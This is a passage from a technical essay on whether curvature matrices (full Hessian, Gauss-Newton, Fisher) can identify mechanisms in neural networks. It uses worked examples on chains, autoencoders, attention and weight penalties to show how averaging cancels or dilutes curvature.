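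At θ*, the Hessian of L_B contains only products of output derivatives. With squared error, it is the averaged Gauss-Newton matrix up to a constant factor, and with the KL divergence, it is the Fisher matrix. Using L_B therefore means there is no need to choose between the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix at θ*, only between the two distances. Squared distance weights all output changes equally, while the KL divergence gives less weight to changes on inputs where the network is confident.

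The agreement between the matrices ends when the parameters move away from θ*, because the outputs then no longer match their targets. For the chain with u = 1 and input 1, take ½(uv − 1)² as the behavioural loss and reduce v from its original value of 1 (own arithmetic):

| v | Output error | Gauss-Newton matrix | Full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | [[0.25, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | [[0.25, 0], [0, 1]] |
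| 0 | −1 | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0, −1], [−1, 1]] |

When v is halved, the coupling in the full Hessian is zero, so clustering would split the mechanism. When v is set to zero, the full Hessian is indefinite. This affects any method that removes part of a network and then computes the curvature of what is left.

Even the curvature at θ* can give a poor estimate of the effect of large changes. The quadratic approximation gives a loss of 0.5 for removing one weight of the chain and 2 for removing both. The true loss is 0.5 in both cases, because the output is zero as soon as one weight is zero (own arithmetic). Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a related one-parameter case with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The Hessian at w = 0 contains only the quadratic term, but if c = 0.01, the quartic term is equally large at w = 0.01 and 100 times as large at w = 0.1. They therefore propose counting parameters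 at a chosen level of loss rather than in the limit of infinitely small changes, but describe the choice of level as an open problem.

### Within layers and between layers

If a method does use the training loss, the architecture determines which Hessian entries the residual term can affect. In a plain ReLU network, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer as long as the other layers stay fixed and no unit switches on or off. The output's second derivative with respect to two weights in the same layer is therefore zero, but it can be nonzero for weights in different layers. Hong and colleagues give the example w₂·ReLU(w₁x), whose second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is x when the unit is on.

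A method that groups weights within one layer of such a network gets the same matrix from the full Hessian and from Gauss-Newton. The two matrices can differ only for mechanisms that span several layers. K-FAC without cross-layer couplings leaves out the cross-layer entries where they differ.

The zeros within a layer do not reflect the effect of a unit switching on or off. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has one weight of −0.1 and input 1 (own example). Its output and all derivatives are zero, so neither matrix gives the weight any curvature, but raising the weight by 0.3 turns the unit on and raises its output to 0.2. Dauphin and colleagues describe the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which standard software replaces with zero. A finite step can detect the change in slope that the spike represents. Dauphin and colleagues compared the gradient penalty, which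 uses the Hessian at a single point, with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that takes its gradient a short distance away from the current weights. Unlike the gradient penalty, sharpness-aware minimisation worked with ReLU as well as with GELU.

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its second derivative is φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the normal density. This is about 0.80 at z = 0 and −0.11 at z = 2, so the residual term now has entries within a layer, and their sign depends on the unit's input as well as on the output error. In a network of one GELU unit with weight 0 and input 1, the Gauss-Newton curvature of the weight is 0.25. If the output is 1 below the label, the residual term subtracts 0.80 and the full curvature is −0.55. If the output is about 0.31 below the label, the two terms cancel,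 and a method that discards flat directions would remove a weight that the output depends on (own arithmetic).

### Attention and layer normalisation

Transformers, the networks used in current language models, combine ordinary layers with self-attention, which moves information between the tokens of a text. For each token, a query matrix and a key matrix produce scores for all tokens, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of vectors that a value matrix produces.

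In *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derived the full Hessian of one self-attention layer under squared error. The residual term is zero between value weights and generally non-zero between query weights, between key weights, and between weights of different kinds. A small case shows why (own example). Suppose two tokens have values v and 0 and scores qk and 0. The output is then σ(qk)v, where σ is the logistic function. This is linear in v, so the second derivative for v alone is zero. Because σ is nonlinear, the second derivatives for q alone and k alone are generally not zero. Without the softmax, the output would be qkv, which is linear in each weight separately, so all three of these derivatives would be zero. Ormaniec and colleagues prove that removing the softmax from the full layer leaves only the parts of the residual term that link different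 matrices.

The residual term can be large in the query part. Suppose that k = v = 1 in the miniature version and the first token receives 99% of the attention. The Gauss-Newton curvature of q is then about 0.0001. With an output error of only 0.1, the residual term adds or subtracts about 0.001, ten times as much (own arithmetic). Ormaniec and colleagues found a sign of the same imbalance when they measured the Hessian of a single GPT-2 block on a digit-addition task. As they scaled up the token embeddings, the query part of the full Hessian grew roughly with the fifth power of the scale. In their theory, the residual term grows at this rate if we leave aside the output error, while the Gauss-Newton part grows with the sixth power. The test used cross-entropy, and the value part of the residual term was zero there too.

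Two of their other results affect how thresholds should be set, whichever matrix a method uses. Entries in the query part of the Hessian were about 100 times smaller than entries in the value part, so a single cut-off for the whole layer could count weights as unused only because they belong to the query part. And if every token attends to exactly one token, both terms of the Hessian are zero for queries and keys. An attention head that has learned to attend almost entirely to one token would therefore have almost no curvature in the query and key weights that select it.

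A complete transformer block also contains layer normalisation, which centres each token's vector and divides it by its standard deviation. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev et al., 2025) extends the derivation to a block with layer normalisation, a ReLU feed-forward layer and skip connections around each part, for any twice-differentiable loss. The paper attributes the non-trivial residual term in transformers to softmax and layer normalisation. In its block, normalisation comes after attention, so the divisor depends on the value weights and the output is no longer linear in them. The residual term's block for the value weights is therefore zero for the attention layer alone, but need not be zero in a whole model.

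### Evidence on size and consequences

Much of the early evidence comes from training. Dauphin and colleagues compared GELU with ReLU and also tested a family of functions between the two. With a fixed gradient penalty, their image classifiers became less accurate as the function approached ReLU, but without the penalty accuracy stayed about the same. They also studied weight noise, which adds random numbers to the weights during training and thereby penalises the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. Penalising only the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6%, while weight noise and a penalty on the full Hessian trace, which both include the residual term, improved it little.

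The residual term was thus large enough to change the outcome of training in these networks. But accuracy measures its size only indirectly, and a trace leaves out the couplings between parameters, which a clustering method uses.

Hong and colleagues measured the relative size of the residual term, as its norm divided by the norm of the full Hessian, in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They chose tanh units so that the term would not vanish within layers. Its relative size fell sharply during training and then levelled off. It was larger in deeper networks and changed little with width.

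Hong and colleagues mainly studied how the choice of matrix affects influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if certain examples were missing from the training data. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the prediction by the inverse of the Hessian and then by the gradients of those examples. To measure the true effects, they drew 100 random halves of the training set of 1,617 images and trained 50 networks on each half, or 5,000 networks per setting. They scored each matrix by how well the ranking of the halves by estimated effect matched the ranking by true effect. They then replaced the full Hessian with matrices that take less compute, starting with the Gauss-Newton matrix, then a version without cross-layer couplings, and finally two forms of K-FAC.

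The following shares belong to the first step alone, in networks with 8 hidden layers of 16 units:

| Training epochs | Share of the total approximation error | Share of the total loss in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.52% | 71.59% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 19.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 5.19% |

After 10 epochs, dropping the residual term caused less than 5% of the approximation error but most of the loss in quality. After 1,000 epochs, it contributed little to that loss, almost all of which came from the K-FAC steps and the missing cross-layer couplings. The effect varied less regularly with depth than with training time. At 100 epochs, dropping the residual term accounted for 11.70% of the lost quality in networks with 1 hidden layer, 39.73% with 4 and 19.35% with 8.

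These percentages give each step's share of a gap, not the size of the gap. Hong and colleagues warn of considerable uncertainty early in training and in deep networks, where the residual term appeared to matter most. They tested no transformers. When inverting the matrices, they ignored all eigenvalues below 0.0001 in size, and they did not test other cut-offs.

Influence estimation is also a different task from grouping. It needs the inverse of the averaged matrix, in which the flattest directions count most, while grouping methods use the couplings or eigenvectors of the matrix itself. Influence estimation also predicts the result of retraining, which depends on the labels. The residual term contains the output errors, so it may belong in that calculation but not in a description of what the network computes. The study therefore supports keeping the residual term for influence estimates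 early in training, but it gives no direct reason to keep it for grouping.

The overall size of the residual term is a poor guide to its effect, and a theorem about squared error makes this precise for flat directions. *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* (Rhee and Byun, 2026) considers squared error plus a ridge penalty, which is λ/2 times the squared distance of the parameters from a fixed centre and adds λ to the curvature in every direction. The paper measures error as the largest difference in any direction between the full curvature and the Gauss-Newton curvature, relative to the Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction. Under the paper's assumptions, the set of all parameter settings with total loss below a small limit includes every global minimum, where this error is below (1 + √2)/8, or about 0.30, and also a point where the error is at least 15/8 and the full Hessian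 is indefinite.

The Gauss-Newton approximation can be poor in directions that leave the outputs unchanged to first order. The squared error contributes no Gauss-Newton curvature there, which leaves only λ, and the residual term from even a small output error can outweigh a small λ. For example, suppose the chain has u = v = 1, input 1 and label 0.998, with λ = 0.001 and the centre at (1, 1) (own example and arithmetic). The output error is 0.002 and the total loss is 0.000002. Along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, the Gauss-Newton curvature is 0.001 and the residual term contributes −0.002, so the full curvature is −0.001. The relative error in this direction is 2. With label 1, the output error would be zero and the two matrices would be identical.

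The size of the residual term also depends on which output the error falls on. Rhee and Byun construct a network with two outputs, only one of which bends along the flat direction, and place the entire error on the other. Several standard bounds, based on the overall size of the error and of the second derivatives, allow a relative error of 2 or more, but the actual relative error is below 1/2048.

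Rhee and Byun prove the theorem but report no measurements on trained networks. The theorem assumes that the model has more parameters than outputs and that the ridge centre lies near parameters that fit the labels exactly, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls parameters towards zero. The point with the indefinite Hessian is not a stationary point, so fully converged training would not end there. However, many networks that researchers interpret have not fully converged. This matters for methods that discard flat directions, because a tiny output error can change the sign of the curvature in those directions.

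## How curvature of opposite sign cancels in the averaged Hessian

Along a single parameter direction, the loss can curve upwards on one input and downwards on another. The averaged Hessian is the mean of the per-input Hessians, so these curvatures can cancel. If the residual terms (the full Hessian minus the Gauss-Newton matrix) cancel only each other, the averaged Gauss-Newton matrix remains and both matrices lead to the same groups. But the residual terms can also cancel the Gauss-Newton curvature, and then a direction that changes the outputs looks unused in the averaged Hessian.

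### Two sources of sign change

On each input, the residual term multiplies the output errors by the second derivatives of the outputs. Either factor can change sign. In the two-label chain, only the error changed sign, because the labels lay on opposite sides of the output.

The second derivative of an attention score can change sign from one token pair to another. With one-number tokens xᵢ and xⱼ and one-number query and key weights q and k, the score before the softmax is q·k·xᵢ·xⱼ. Its second derivative with respect to q and k is xᵢxⱼ, which is 1 for the tokens 1 and 1 and −1 for the tokens 1 and −1. Suppose both weights are 1, the two token pairs are equally common, and the score is treated as the network's output (own example and arithmetic). If the score is always 0.5 above its target, the residual coupling of q and k is 0.5 on the first pair and −0.5 on the second, so it averages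 to zero even though the error never changes sign. If the error is instead 0.5 on the first pair and −0.5 on the second, the residual coupling is 0.5 on both and nothing cancels. The Gauss-Newton coupling is 1 on both pairs in either case.

Whether the residual term cancels therefore depends on the average of error times second derivative, so checking that the errors average to zero is not enough. Ormaniec and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that for linear networks the residual term over a dataset depends on the covariance between output errors and inputs. In networks with GELU units, the sign of the second derivatives also varies with each unit's input.

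### Residual terms that cancel each other

Training often makes the residual terms cancel. In the chain f = u·v·x, the slope of the averaged loss with respect to u is v times the mean of error times input. At a stationary point this slope is zero, so if v is not zero, the mean of error times input must be zero. This mean is also the averaged residual coupling of u and v, so the averaged Hessian equals the averaged Gauss-Newton matrix at every stationary point with non-zero weights, even if the chain fits individual examples badly.

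For instance, let u = v = 1, and let the data contain input 1 with label 3 and input 2 with label 1, equally often (own example and arithmetic):

| | Input 1, label 3 | Input 2, label 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output error | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gauss-Newton coupling | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Residual coupling | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Full coupling | −1 | 6 | 2.5 |

The residual couplings average to zero even though the errors are large and have a nonzero average. A clustering method would group u and v together using either averaged matrix.

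The same reasoning covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output (own derivation). Away from the points where units switch on or off, the only non-zero second derivatives of the output are those between a unit's output weight and its own input weights. They equal the input when the unit is on and zero when it is off. The gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's input weights is the unit's output weight times the mean of the error times these second derivatives. At a stationary point this gradient is zero, so if no output weight is zero, the mean must be zero for every unit, and the averaged residual term vanishes.

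The cancellation occurs because the first and second derivatives are proportional, with the same factor on every input. This proportionality fails when the network has several outputs. A hidden unit then contributes to the outputs along some vector, and a stationary point only constrains the part of the error along that vector. In deeper networks with several units per layer, a stationary point only constrains sums over many paths. In both cases, the residual term can remain after averaging.

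### A residual term that cancels the Gauss-Newton curvature

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. The smallest linear one has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs (own example and arithmetic). Its output for input x is f = w₂(w₁·x), where the encoder w₁ reduces the input to one number and the decoder w₂ maps that number back to two. The inputs e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1) are equally likely, and the loss is ½‖f − x‖². With w₁ = w₂ = e₁, the network reproduces e₁ perfectly and outputs zero for e₂. The mean loss is 0.25, and no other weights give a lower one, because one hidden unit can carry only one direction.

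Now add a·e₂ to the encoder and b·e₂ to the decoder:

| | Input e₁ | Input e₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (1, b) | (a, ab) | |
| Loss | ½b² | ½a² + ½(1 − ab)² | |
| Full Hessian in (a, b) | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, −1], [−1, 0]] | ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |
| Gauss-Newton matrix in (a, b) | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | ½[[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Full curvature along a = b = t | 1 | −1 | 0 |
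| Gauss-Newton curvature along a = b = t | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On input e₂, the second output is 1 too low and its second derivative with respect to a and b is 1, so the residual term contributes a coupling of −1 between the two weights. Raising both weights together lowers the loss on e₂, because the network begins to reproduce it, but also disturbs the reproduction of e₁. These effects cancel in the averaged Hessian, so a = b is a hidden direction.

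With a = b = 0.1, for example, the output on e₁ moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and the output on e₂ moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.01). The loss rises by 0.005 on e₁ and falls by 0.00495 on e₂, so the mean loss rises by only 0.000025.

If we rotate the encoder and decoder together and keep their lengths at 1, the mean loss stays constant at 0.25 as we move from a network that reproduces only e₁ to one that reproduces only e₂. Every network on this path is a minimum, so the averaged Hessian has zero curvature along the path. We get hidden directions whenever the network's outputs change to first order along a continuous family of equally good minima.

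The two averaged matrices also give different groups. The normalised coupling of a and b is 1 in the full Hessian and 0 in the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the other two weights, which read and write the first feature, it is 1 in both. Clustering with the full Hessian therefore gives two groups, one per feature. Clustering with the Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the learned feature's weights together but puts a and b in separate groups.

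The better grouping depends on whether we are describing the current network or one that it might become. At present, a small change in a makes e₂ appear in the first output, and a small change in b makes e₁ appear in the second output, so the two weights have different effects on different inputs. They form a path that carries e₂ to its proper output only when both are non-zero. The full Hessian links a and b because they could serve the same unlearned feature, so the link is a false merge if we are describing the current computation.

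### How closely the curvatures must balance

Exact cancellation required the two inputs to be equally frequent. If e₁ is more frequent, the same network is still the best one, but the curvature along a = b is no longer zero (own arithmetic):

| Share of inputs that are e₁ | Full curvature along a = b = t | Gauss-Newton curvature along a = b = t | Normalised coupling of a and b in the full Hessian |
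|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |

A method with a cut-off of 0.05 would still discard the direction at 51%. At 60%, it would keep the direction, but clustering would probably still join a and b. Below 50%, the curvature is negative and the network is at a saddle point, where the loss falls if the network starts to learn e₂ instead.

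*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) works out this landscape for linear autoencoders of any size, assuming that the data vary by a different amount along each principal direction. The only flat directions at a minimum are then those that change the coordinates of the hidden layer without changing the outputs. The one-unit autoencoder has one such direction, which scales the encoder up and the decoder down. Equal frequencies violate the assumption and add a = b as a second flat direction. The averaged Hessian has zero curvature along both directions, although only the second changes the outputs.

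To cancel the Gauss-Newton curvature in a direction that changes the outputs, the residual term must also be as large as that curvature. It can be that large in the autoencoder because the network fails completely on e₂. Rhee and Byun instead construct a low-loss point where the residual term is small compared with the Gauss-Newton curvature in every direction orthogonal to those that leave the outputs unchanged to first order, so the full curvature stays positive in all these directions. When a network fits its data well, the second kind of cancellation therefore mainly affects directions whose Gauss-Newton curvature was already small, including those of rarely used mechanisms.

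### Null directions under a weight penalty

Most training adds a penalty on the size of the weights, so the full Hessian of the penalised loss includes the penalty's curvature. In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) compared the null directions of this Hessian (those with zero curvature) with those of the Fisher matrix. Their penalty was β/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

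Their smallest model is again a chain of two weights, whose product should equal a target strength η. If β is smaller than η, the two weights are equal at the penalised minimum and their product is η − β. The curvature of the penalised loss there is 2(η − β) along the direction that changes the product. It is 2β along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, which leaves the product unchanged to first order. The Fisher matrix gives zero curvature along this second direction for any penalty.

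A penalty can therefore cause grouping by the full Hessian to put the chain's two weights in separate groups (own arithmetic). With η = 1 and β = 0.5, the curvature is 1 both in the direction that changes the product of the weights and in the direction that preserves it, so the full Hessian is the identity matrix and the weights have no coupling. For output noise of variance 1, the Fisher matrix is [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which gives a normalised coupling of 1. With β = 0.8, the curvature in the direction that preserves the product is 1.6, four times that in the other direction. The residual terms no longer cancel because the penalty pulls the product below its target, which makes the average error nonzero.

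For larger networks, the comparison builds on Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, who derived all Hessian eigenvalues of a penalised linear network with one hidden layer. A feature in this setting is an input direction that the network should map to an output direction with a certain strength η, and the network learns the features whose strength exceeds β. Ersoy and colleagues sort the directions in parameter space into four kinds. The last column gives their numbers for a network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units, 10 outputs and 4 learned features (own arithmetic from their formulas):

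| Kind of direction | Curvature in the penalised Hessian | Curvature in the Fisher matrix | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations of the hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Stretches of the hidden layer | 2β | 0 | 34 |
| Weights of unused hidden units | β, β + η or β − η | 0 | 72 |
| Directions that change the outputs to first order | depends on the data | positive | 64 |

The Fisher matrix has curvature in 64 of the 200 directions. The penalised Hessian generally has curvature in 170. In 106 of these, moving the parameters has no first-order effect on the outputs, and the curvature comes from the penalty and the output errors. A method that counts every curved direction of the Hessian as used would greatly overestimate how much of this network is used.

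If training included the penalty, leaving it out when computing the Hessian does not solve the problem. Ersoy and colleagues show that the rotations in the first row then have a curvature of exactly −β. Their curvature in the penalised loss is zero because the penalty's upward curvature cancels the error's downward curvature. Zero happens to be the right answer, since rotating the hidden layer does not change the outputs, whereas the Hessian of the error alone would show curvature along these rotations.

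The hidden direction of the autoencoder belongs to the last row. Ladewig and colleagues find that directions that tilt a learned feature towards an unlearned one have curvatures proportional to the sum and the difference of the two strengths. Both papers assume that all strengths differ, but if two are equal, their difference is zero, which gives the cancellation along a = b.

These two curvatures do not contain β, so the penalty cannot reveal the hidden direction. With β = 0.1 in the autoencoder, the first components of the encoder and decoder shrink from 1 to about 0.89, and the averaged Gauss-Newton matrix in (a, b) falls from 0.5 to 0.4 times the identity. The penalty adds 0.1 to both diagonal entries of the full Hessian, which restores it to ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. The curvature along the direction that only rescales the encoder and decoder rises from zero to 0.2 (own arithmetic). A method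 that used the penalised Hessian would therefore keep this rescaling direction, which has no effect on the outputs, and discard the hidden direction that changes them.

The Fisher matrix, too, misses an effect in the third row. An unused hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, so it behaves like the output w₁·w₂ with both weights at zero. Changing the incoming and outgoing weights together has only a second-order effect on the output, which the Fisher matrix does not contain.

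All these results are exact calculations for linear networks. Ersoy and colleagues call it a natural experiment to track the Hessian or Fisher spectrum as a nonlinear network trains, but they did not run it.

### The argument that cancellation hides mechanisms

We can now state the case against the averaged full Hessian as an argument with five premises:

1. If a direction in parameter space matters on an input, it has non-zero curvature in the full Hessian for that input.
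2. This curvature can be positive on some inputs and negative on others.
3. If the positive and negative curvatures balance, the averaged curvature is close to zero.
4. A method that discards flat directions will then discard this one.
5. The direction belongs to a mechanism of the network.

It would follow that such a method can lose a mechanism that it would have found by looking at single inputs.

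The second, third and fourth premises hold in the autoencoder. The first holds in many cases but not all, because the two terms of the Hessian can also cancel on a single input, as they did for the GELU unit in the previous section. This exception strengthens the case against using the full Hessian.

The argument's fifth premise is weak. In the autoencoder, a and b are both zero after training, so the weights have no component along a = b, and deleting this direction from the weight vector does not change the network. A method that deletes it overlooks a way the outputs could change, but loses nothing the network uses to compute them.

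For whole hidden units, the second kind of cancellation never hides the mechanism (own derivation). Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, and all input and output weights of one unit are multiplied by 1 + t. The unit's contribution h to the outputs becomes (1 + t)²h, whose first and second derivatives at t = 0 are both 2h. At a stationary point, the mean of error times first derivative is zero, so the mean of error times second derivative is also zero. The residual term therefore adds nothing along this direction, and the averaged curvature equals the Gauss-Newton curvature. With squared error, that curvature is zero only if the unit contributes nothing on any input. A weight penalty does not change this result, because the residual term becomes negative and the penalty's curvature exactly cancels it.

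This protection requires a stationary point and only covers the direction that makes a whole unit stronger or weaker. If a mechanism uses parts of several units, as circuit superposition would allow, its vector is usually not such a direction, and the residual term could offset its curvature. Couplings are not protected, since the full Hessian can link a and b in the autoencoder even though the network does not use them together. The argument therefore shows that cancellation can hide output changes and distort groups, but to show that it hides mechanisms, we would need a network in which the hidden direction overlaps with weights the network uses.

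### The reply that the residual term describes mistakes

A defender of curvature-based grouping can accept all this and reply that the full Hessian is the wrong matrix to use. A mechanism is part of what a network computes, and the network computes the same outputs whatever labels we compare them with. The residual term depends on how those outputs differ from the labels, so we should not expect it to identify mechanisms, and a cancellation that involves it is not evidence about whether curvature can find them.

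The autoencoder supports this reply, because its hidden direction comes from the network's failure to reproduce e₂. If we use the network's own outputs as targets, as the behavioural loss does, the averaged matrix in (a, b) is ½[[1, 0], [0, 1]] and every change in a or b has positive curvature. This matrix is again the Gauss-Newton matrix, and *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same result for squared error on the training inputs.

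The method in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) relies on the same fact. It uses the Gauss-Newton matrix at a reference network to find directions in which the network's parameters can move without changing its outputs. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the flat directions are those with the smallest eigenvalues. The method does not need to store the matrix, because it can multiply the matrix by a vector with one forward and one backward derivative calculation.

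The first of two objections to the reply is that the residual term depends on more than the network's errors, because it multiplies each error by a second derivative of the network's output. Dauphin and colleagues interpret the Gauss-Newton part as information about exploiting the features a network already has, and the residual term as information about exploring new ones, such as the benefit of moving to a region where different neurons are active. The link between a and b fits this interpretation, since it reflects how the network could begin to learn e₂. The residual term is therefore useful for studying how mechanisms form during training, but that doesn't make it a good guide to the mechanisms of a finished network.

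The second objection is that a direction can be null in the Fisher matrix and still have a second-order effect. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) studies how well data determine a model's parameters. If the model fits exactly, the uncertainty in the parameters along such a direction grows with the square root of the disturbance in the data. If it does not, the residual term can give the direction positive curvature, in which case the uncertainty grows only in proportion to the disturbance.

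For example, a model with output w² has zero Gauss-Newton curvature at w = 0 because the slope of w² is zero there (own example and arithmetic). Changing w to 0.01 or −0.01 still raises the output by 0.0001. If the label is −1, the output error is 1 and w has a curvature of 2 in the full Hessian, which therefore detects a parameter that the Gauss-Newton matrix misses.

The objection is correct, but using the full Hessian does not reliably fix the problem. The curvature of w is −2 when the label is 1 and +2 when it is the other label, so if both labels are equally common, the average is zero and neither averaged matrix detects w. A finite change in w would still reveal its effect, as would the second derivative of the output, which is 2 for either label.

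## What averaging preserves and loses in a positive semidefinite matrix

Gauss-Newton and Fisher curvatures are never negative, so they cannot offset each other when averaged, as the full Hessian's curvatures did along the autoencoder's hidden direction. Averaging can still make a direction's curvature very small and completely remove a coupling between two parameters.

### Why nonnegative curvatures cannot cancel

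On input x, a small parameter change d changes the outputs by Jₓd to first order, where Jₓ is the matrix of output derivatives on that input. With squared error, the Gauss-Newton curvature along d is the sum of the squared output changes. The averaged matrix G therefore satisfies

dᵀGd = meanₓ ‖Jₓd‖².

A mean of squares is zero only if every square is zero. So if the averaged curvature along d is zero, moving the parameters along d changes no output to first order on any input in the dataset. For a continuous distribution of inputs, there may be exceptions, but their total probability is zero.

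With cross-entropy, the curvature on one input is the variance of the changes in the logits. This variance is zero only if all logits change by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Averaging the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix over inputs therefore doesn't hide any direction that changes the outputs (for a classifier, the probabilities) to first order.

When positive semidefinite matrices are averaged over inputs, the directions that are flat on average are exactly those that are flat on every input. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states this for any sum of such matrices, and *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) builds an algorithm on it. To find parameter changes that are flat for a whole dataset, the algorithm takes a random change and removes the part that has curvature on one batch of data, then repeats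 this batch by batch until almost no curvature is left. This does not work for the full Hessian, under which the autoencoder's hidden direction is flat on average but not on either input.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in the average. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix (the number of independent directions with curvature) is at most the number of inputs times the number of outputs. With 1,000 images and 10 outputs, a network with a million parameters has at least 990,000 flat directions, whatever it has learned (own arithmetic). A random sample of 10,000 inputs also has a 37% chance of missing a mechanism that the network uses on one input in 10,000.

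### Effects that begin at second order

The guarantee does not cover effects that begin at second order. A weight can have zero curvature even when the network is using it, unlike the weights in the earlier examples (w₁·w₂ and w² with all weights at zero). Suppose a network divides by the length of its weight vector, as a simplified form of normalisation, so that its output is w₁x/√(w₁² + w₂²), with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and x = 1 (own example and arithmetic). Rescaling w₁ leaves the output at 1. Raising w₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by only 0.005, because the effect grows with the square of the change. Both weights have zero curvature, so a method that discards flat directions would discard the whole network, even though the output depends on the weights and falls to 0 if we exchange their values.

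*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* corrects for such effects. After each small step along flat directions, the method takes a few gradient steps that bring the outputs back towards those of the original network. If the outputs still differ too much, it recomputes the flat directions at the new weights.

The same study shows that flat directions can matter to a mechanism even when the outputs stay nearly the same. It applied the method to 64-unit recurrent networks trained to remember three binary values. Each original network stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, which are internal states that do not change without new input. After many steps, the fixed points had disappeared, and the state kept drifting within one of eight separate regions. The network still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. Curvature measures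 changes in the outputs, so it can't show whether a parameter change replaces one internal computation with another that produces the same outputs.

### Couplings that cancel

The curvature along a direction is an average of squares, while the coupling between two parameters is an average of products. For a network with one output and squared error, the coupling of θ₁ and θ₂ on one input is the product of the output's derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, which is negative if those derivatives have opposite signs.

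Take f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability (own example and arithmetic). The output derivatives are x₁ and x₂, so the per-input matrix is [[1, s], [s, 1]] with s = x₁x₂:

| Inputs | Per-input matrix | Curvature along (1, 1) | Curvature along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal signs | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Opposite signs | [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] | 0 | 2 |
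| Average | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

The averaged matrix has no flat direction, as the guarantee requires. But the normalised coupling between the two weights is 1 on every input and 0 in the averaged matrix, so clustering on the average would separate weights that the network always uses together.

The averaged coupling therefore depends on how the signs of the inputs are correlated. If the signs are equal on 75% of inputs, the normalised coupling is 0.5, and if they are always equal, it is 1. The network uses both weights on every input in all these cases. In the chain u·v·x, by contrast, the ratio of the two derivatives is the same on every input, so their product never changes sign and averaging can't cancel the coupling.

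Whether separating θ₁ and θ₂ is a false split depends on the criterion for a mechanism. A second network, which outputs |θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂|, provides a comparison (own example). With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1 in both networks, the second outputs 3 if the inputs have the same sign and 1 if they have opposite signs. It needs both weights to detect whether the signs match, because it would always output 2 without θ₂ and always output 1 without θ₁. In the additive network, removing one weight leaves the other's contribution unchanged.

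| Criterion for putting two weights in one mechanism | Additive network | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses them on the same inputs | One mechanism | One mechanism |
| They change the output by the same amount, ignoring sign | One mechanism | One mechanism |
| Their effects on the output have the same sign across inputs | Two mechanisms | Two mechanisms |
| The computation fails if either is missing | Two mechanisms | One mechanism |

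The split is an error wherever the table gives one mechanism. By the last criterion, it is correct for the additive network and wrong for the other. Both networks have the same per-input matrices, because taking the absolute value either flips the sign of both derivatives or leaves both unchanged, so no method that uses only these matrices can satisfy this criterion in both cases. The second derivatives of the output don't help either, since they are zero in both networks at these weights. Removing weights does distinguish the networks.

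In Mayner's experiment, joint use did better than output effect. This supports the first criterion, by which the averaged matrix makes a false split in both networks, but it does not show that cancelling couplings caused the poor result for output effect.

### Dilution

If a network uses a mechanism on a fraction p of inputs, and the mechanism's direction has curvature c on those inputs and 0 on all others, its averaged curvature is p·c. This dilution never reduces the curvature to zero, but it can bring it below any cut-off above zero. Suppose that a network has four mechanisms in separate, orthogonal directions (own example and arithmetic):

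| Mechanism | Share of inputs that use it | Curvature when used | Averaged curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | All | 1 | 1 |
| Rare, with a large effect | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rare, with an ordinary effect | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Common, with a tiny effect | All | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A cut-off at 5% of the largest curvature would discard the second mechanism, although its curvature is 100 times that of the first on the inputs where the network uses it. A lower cut-off would keep it, but no cut-off can keep one of the last two mechanisms and discard the other, even though one is as important on its own inputs as the common mechanism is on all inputs, and the other hardly matters on any input.

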